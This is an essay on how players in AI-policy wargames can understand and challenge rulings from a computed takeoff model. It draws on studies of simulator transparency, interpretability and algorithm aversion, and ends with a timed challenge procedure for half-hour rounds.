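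With a rate of three, the fourth generation would have had 81,000 cases instead of three million. The difference could also have changed which response made sense. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine in the scenario. If health workers had vaccinated 50 contacts of every patient, they would have needed about 6 million doses over all four generations with a rate of three, and about 167 million with a rate of ten. Tracing and vaccinating contacts would have been feasible at the lower rate, but at the higher rate the country would have run out of vaccine during the third generation.

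## Whether players can question a computed result in the time a game allows

Perla, Markowitz and colleagues wrote in a 2004 CNA report on wargame design for the US Naval War College that real wargames are about people making decisions and dealing with the consequences. When a computer model helps produce those consequences, players may not know where a result came from or whether to believe it.

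A ruling can be especially hard to question if it mixes an umpire's judgment with a model's output. Players can argue with an umpire they think was unfair or point to a table entry they think is wrong, but if nobody explains how a ruling combines the two, they don't know which to dispute. An umpire who takes advice from a takeoff model can avoid this by announcing the model's figure alongside the ruling.

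*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a report on how games fail, borrows the term "magic circle" for the time and place a game creates, in which players accept the limits of the rules. Arguing about a result takes players out of the circle. But the report also calls a game healthy if it meets its objectives, and by that standard some arguments are worth having. If an exercise is meant to teach officials what would be lost in a pause, ten minutes of arguing about whether the computed loss is right could be worthwhile.

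Designers who promise a transparent model may mean that they have published its formulas, that players will understand it, or that players can get a ruling changed, and one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Gan's model is public and runs in a browser, so anyone can check a ruling after the game, but a player who first hears of the model at the start of a half-hour round won't understand it by the end. Free Kriegsspiel had no detailed rules to publish, but officers could hear the umpire's reasons and disagree with them.

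### Showing players how a simulator works

Business schools use simulated companies in teaching, and some researchers have tested whether students manage them better when they know how the simulation works. In *Structural Transparency as an Element of Business Simulators*, Größler had 34 graduate students run a company through three 45-minute scenarios. Twelve of them first had a 45-minute lecture, with exercises, on which parts of the simulated company affect which others, and could open help pages on the subject while they played. Ten had the same help pages but an unrelated lecture on financial ratios. The other twelve had the unrelated lecture and ordinary help pages.

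Only the students who had the lecture on the simulation clearly improved on a test of how the company would respond to decisions. They also did better than the control group in the last scenario, where the company was near bankruptcy. The help pages made no measurable difference on their own, and students rarely opened them. The two groups that had them averaged about 11 and 13 visits over 45 game periods.

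The experiment was small, and the students chose their own groups, though without knowing how the groups differed. Test scores correlated only weakly with game scores (about 0.15), so a student could explain the company quite well and still run it badly. *Enhancing Learning Capabilities by Providing Transparency in Business Simulators* (Größler, Maier and Milling, 2000) also reports an experiment on showing players a simulator's structure, and concludes that the subject needs more research.

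A larger experiment in Germany tested the effect of seeing a model's structure separately from the effect of practising with it. 247 university students played the prime minister of a developing country for 50 simulated years, setting spending on education, health and roads every five years. Before the game, one group read a text. A second group could move sliders for each kind of spending and see graphs of the results as often as they liked. A third group had the same sliders and graphs inside a diagram that showed what caused what.

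The students who practised did much better. Median income per person at the end, after interest on the national debt, was 359 for the readers, 921 for those who had only the sliders and 842 for those who also had the diagram. The difference between the last two groups wasn't statistically significant. The diagram helped students describe a good strategy, but they didn't turn that into better results.

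Both experiments suggest preparing players before the game instead of handing them documentation during it. Players with fifteen minutes to decide on a pause are unlikely to open a help page about research elasticity. A lecture might work, but Größler's lasted longer than a round of the AI Futures Project's exercise. It would probably be a better use of time to have players spend ten minutes with the browser version of Gan's model, cutting the research share and watching the end date move.

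The students were trying to manage a country well, so the purpose of practice was to learn how the model behaved. Practice has a drawback in a competitive AI exercise, because teams may also learn the model's gaps, such as a cut in research too small to register on a printed card.

### Whether people notice a model's mistakes

A player who understands a model ought to be better at noticing its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model. Some could see its formula, which added a set dollar amount for each bathroom and each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same either way, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers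 presented the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw a simple formula with two inputs were best at guessing what the model would predict, which is a fair measure of understanding. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a model with eight inputs and no formula, even though following it would have helped them do better on ordinary apartments.

The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added a large amount for each bathroom and didn't adjust for the odd combination, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

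In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and seeing the formula then did not make them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, a message warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they got no warning, but the difference largely disappeared among those who did. The researchers think the extra numbers had overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself.

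Officials in an exercise might be better or worse than the participants at spotting a model's mistakes. The participants were members of the public who worked alone and had little reason to distrust the model, while officials have colleagues to consult and a reason to look for mistakes that hurt their team. But most people have some idea of what a third bathroom adds to the price of a home, and nobody has a comparable sense of what happens in the second month of an AI takeoff.

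Two of the remedies are quick enough to use in a game anyway. Each team can write down the result it expects before the umpire announces the model's figure. The operator can also flag unusual inputs, such as research compute set to zero or a company that doubles its chips in one turn. Takeoff models are most likely to mislead in these cases because their builders mostly had ordinary growth in mind.

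### Accepting a model one may adjust

People often refuse to use a model once they know it makes mistakes, even if they make bigger ones themselves. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to reduce this reluctance. In the first of their three studies, 288 people at a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, but the researchers told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

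One group had to choose between the model's forecasts, unchanged, and their own. A second group could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. The second and third groups were considerably more likely than the first to choose the model, and they made better forecasts as a result. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

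The second study varied how large an adjustment people could make and found that the size made little difference. People wanted some control but didn't seem to need much. In the third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the model was better than they were.

Players might accept a model's ruling much more readily if they could change it slightly, which is encouraging for an organiser who worries about disputes. But this should worry anyone who wants players to find the model's faults, because the right to make small adjustments raised people's opinion of the model without improving the model itself. An organiser could win acceptance for a bad takeoff model in the same way.

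The incentives are different too. In the studies, people who adjusted a forecast earned more by being right. A company team that adjusts its capability from 0.42 to 0.45 gains an advantage over its rivals whether or not 0.45 is more plausible. If players could adjust the result directly, they would soon be giving themselves a small bonus every turn. It is safer to let them correct the inputs and argue for a different result, and leave the decision to the umpire. Dietvorst and his colleagues tested adjustments to a model's output, so their findings don't show whether a right to correct inputs would make people as willing to accept the model's results.

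### A climate negotiation and an irrigation game

In World Climate, a role-play of the United Nations climate negotiations, players get computed results throughout the game. Each team represents a country or a group of countries and pledges when its emissions will stop rising, when they will start to fall and how fast. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a climate model that calculates the resulting warming by 2100 almost at once. The first pledges usually fall short of the goal, and the teams negotiate again.

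Juliette Rooney-Varga, John Sterman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries, and published the results in PLOS ONE in 2018. Participants knew more about climate change afterwards, felt more urgency and more hope, and were more inclined to act. The increase in inclination to act was linked to gains in urgency but not to gains in knowledge. The study compared the same people before and after, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the role-play.

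World Climate shows that a live model can fit into a negotiation without spoiling it. Its designers made this easier by asking each team for only a few numbers and giving everyone the same headline result. An AI exercise could do the same with a form asking for the research share, the safety share and any change in chip orders. But the surveys measured learning and motivation, not whether participants would have noticed if C-ROADS had been wrong. Climate modellers can also check their work against a long record of measurements, so a World Climate facilitator can answer a sceptical delegate better than an umpire with a takeoff model could.

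In 2001, Olivier Barreteau, François Bousquet and Jean-Marie Attonaty used a game to explain a model. They had built a simulation of irrigated farming in the Senegal River valley, in which many simulated farmers followed rules about things like water and credit. It was too complicated to explain to the farmers it described, so the researchers turned a simplified version into a role-play in which the players acted out the rules themselves. The players could then relate what happened in the simulation to what they had just done, and say where its rules didn't match the way they farmed.

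An AI exercise could use a practice turn in the same way. One player would hand out tokens representing chips, another would decide which experiments get them, and a third would deliver new chips each month. Within a few minutes they would see chips pile up during a pause, which is the part of Gan's model most likely to surprise players. People who work at AI companies might object that chip deliveries wouldn't continue during a pause, or that staff would leave, and the designers could change the rules before the real game.

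The farmers knew irrigation from experience, an advantage these players wouldn't have. AI company staff can correct a rule about chip deliveries, but they have never seen an AI do all of a company's research. A practice turn can help them understand that part of the model, but it won't make them better able to judge whether it is right.

### How long a computed turn takes

The player who complained about quick ad hoc rulings had been in one AI exercise that lasted an hour and a half and another that lasted more than six hours. Rounds in the AI Futures Project session that Adler described took half an hour. At that pace, the shorter exercise has room for three rounds and the longer one for about twelve. Military games often have far more time. Global 21 ran for nine days of 20 hours each, and Compton and colleagues write that traditional games at the Naval War College usually leave adjudication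 for the night between turns. An hour-long computation can run during that night, but it would take up two half-hour rounds of an AI exercise.

Computing time is only part of the delay. Größler's *The Influence of Decision Time on Performance* distinguishes the time a player takes to decide from the time a simulator takes to process the decision. In a game with several teams and an umpire, someone also has to turn each move into inputs, check the output and explain it.

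The table gives rough estimates, not measurements, of these delays for a game with three teams. The hour for running the large model comes from an example Compton and colleagues use to warn about slow models. The small model is one like Gan's, and the large one is a detailed simulation of the kind military gamers use.

| Step | Small model (estimate) | Large model (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the moves into inputs and confirm them with the teams | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |
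| Run the model | Under a second | 60 minutes |
| Check the output | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Explain the results | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 8 minutes | 100 minutes |

If the organisers added this time to half-hour rounds, a six-hour game would have nine rounds instead of twelve with the small model, and two with the large one. The 90-minute game would have two rounds with the small model and couldn't finish one with the large one.

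A faster computer wouldn't save much time with either model. The small model already runs in no noticeable time, and the large one would still need 40 minutes of human work per turn if it ran instantly. Organisers would save more time by simplifying the inputs and the explanation. The small model adds less than 8 minutes, because an umpire without a model also needs time to think and explain.

In Global 21, a few players served as "Battle Watch" officers, who stayed with the adjudicators and made the tactical decisions the simulation needed while it ran. A similar arrangement could save a few more minutes in an AI exercise. Each team could leave one member with the operator to answer questions, such as whether its chip orders still stand, while the others keep negotiating.

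Teams also miss deadlines. Größler describes simulators that move on after a fixed time whether or not the player has finished, and the simplest of them reuse the player's last valid input. An AI exercise could similarly keep last turn's division of compute unless the team changes it. Players should know this rule in advance, because a team that paused last turn and then argued past the deadline would stay paused.

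It isn't clear how much time pressure harms decisions. Größler cites earlier research in which people controlled a simulated system much less well when it advanced automatically. But in his own small study of a predator-prey game, players given 0.8 seconds per period did slightly better than those given 1.6 seconds, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. We can't infer much from either result about a team of officials with fifteen minutes.

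### A challenge that fits a half-hour round

Players could question computed results within a half-hour round if the organisers keep the model small and set time aside for it. One possible timetable for three teams is:

1. **Minutes 0 to 15:** Each team agrees on its move and fills in a form. The form asks how much compute the team is moving, where it comes from, when the change starts and when it ends. The team also writes down the result it expects.
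2. **Minutes 15 to 19:** The operator enters the moves and reads the inputs back to each team, which confirms or corrects them.
3. **Minutes 19 to 20:** The operator runs the model and flags anything unusual.
4. **Minutes 20 to 23:** The umpire announces the results, with the model's figure, any departure from it and a one-sentence reason.
5. **Minutes 23 to 28:** Each team may make one challenge. It has to name a wrong input, something the model leaves out or a parameter it disputes.
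6. **Minutes 28 to 30:** The umpire rules on the challenges and a notetaker records them.

The umpire should handle each of the three grounds for a challenge differently. A wrong input is a mistake of fact, so the operator corrects it and runs the model again. If the model leaves something out, the umpire consults the list of agreed overrides or makes a judgment. A disputed parameter should stay fixed until the game ends, because earlier rulings for every team depended on it. But the umpire can show the team what the result would have been with another value, using a card the designers prepared beforehand.

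The surprising delay from the worked example is a good test case. At month 12, a company team announces a six-month pause in capability research and writes on its form that it expects to finish six months late. The umpire then announces a delay of 4.4 months, so the team knows before any argument starts that its estimate differs from the model's by 1.6 months.

The umpire's one-sentence reason could be "Your chips kept arriving while you paused, so you restart with twice as many." A sceptical player can roughly check the figure on a phone. Twice the chips make the work go 1.41 times as fast, so the six months of work left would take 6 ÷ 1.41, or a little over four months.

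If the team accepts the arithmetic, it can still challenge the ruling on any of the three grounds:

- **A wrong input:** The team says it cancelled its chip orders when it paused. The operator stops compute growth during the pause and runs the model again, and the delay becomes 6.0 months.
- **A disputed parameter:** One player thinks that twice the chips should make research twice as fast, which means an elasticity of 1. The card shows a delay of 3.5 months for that value and 5.0 months for an elasticity of 0.3. The ruling stays at 4.4 and the notetaker records the objection.
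- **An omission:** Another player says that good researchers would leave a company that had stopped doing research. Gan's model has no researchers in it, so the umpire has to decide whether to add to the delay.

In this case, the question about chip orders matters more than the elasticity. Its answer changes the delay by 1.6 months, while the other elasticities on the card change it by at most 0.9 months. The question is also much easier to settle, since the umpire only has to ask the team. Players who had read the paper might well have spent all five minutes on the elasticity.

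The umpire needs to rule on a challenge immediately only if it changes something that players are about to act on. The chip question can wait until after this round, because the company's capability stays at 0.29 until month 18 whether or not chips arrive. The answer first affects capability in month 21, when the company would be at 0.61 if its compute had kept growing and at 0.49 if it hadn't. With three-month turns and half-hour rounds, the umpire has about an hour to ask the team playing the government whether it would have blocked the deliveries.

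Secrecy is a harder problem than time. Suppose a rival team sees the company at 0.61 in month 21 and challenges the figure as too high for a company that has just paused for six months. To answer, the umpire would have to reveal how many chips the company bought, which the rival may not be entitled to know. Teams should therefore be able to challenge a result during play only if it depends on their own moves or on public information. They can question the rest after the game, once the umpire has revealed everyone's inputs. Under this rule, a company's rivals, who have the strongest motive to find errors in its favour, often can't challenge them during play.

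The record of challenges is useful even when the ruling stands. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* argues that a good design identifies disagreements and preserves them for later research. Compton and colleagues recommend a time-stamped record of each decision that connects the player's reasons to the result. If several teams in different sessions object to the same parameter, the designers have good reason to re-examine it. A parameter that draws no objections may still be wrong, since players may not have understood it well enough to object.

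Nobody appears to have tested a procedure like this in an AI exercise. The designers could test one in a rehearsal by announcing a deliberately wrong result, such as 0.69 for a company when the model's output is 0.49, and seeing whether anyone challenges it within five minutes. They could try the same error on a group that had practised with the model and one that hadn't. If neither group notices, the five minutes for challenges may still make players more willing to accept the model, but the designers couldn't claim that players had checked its results.
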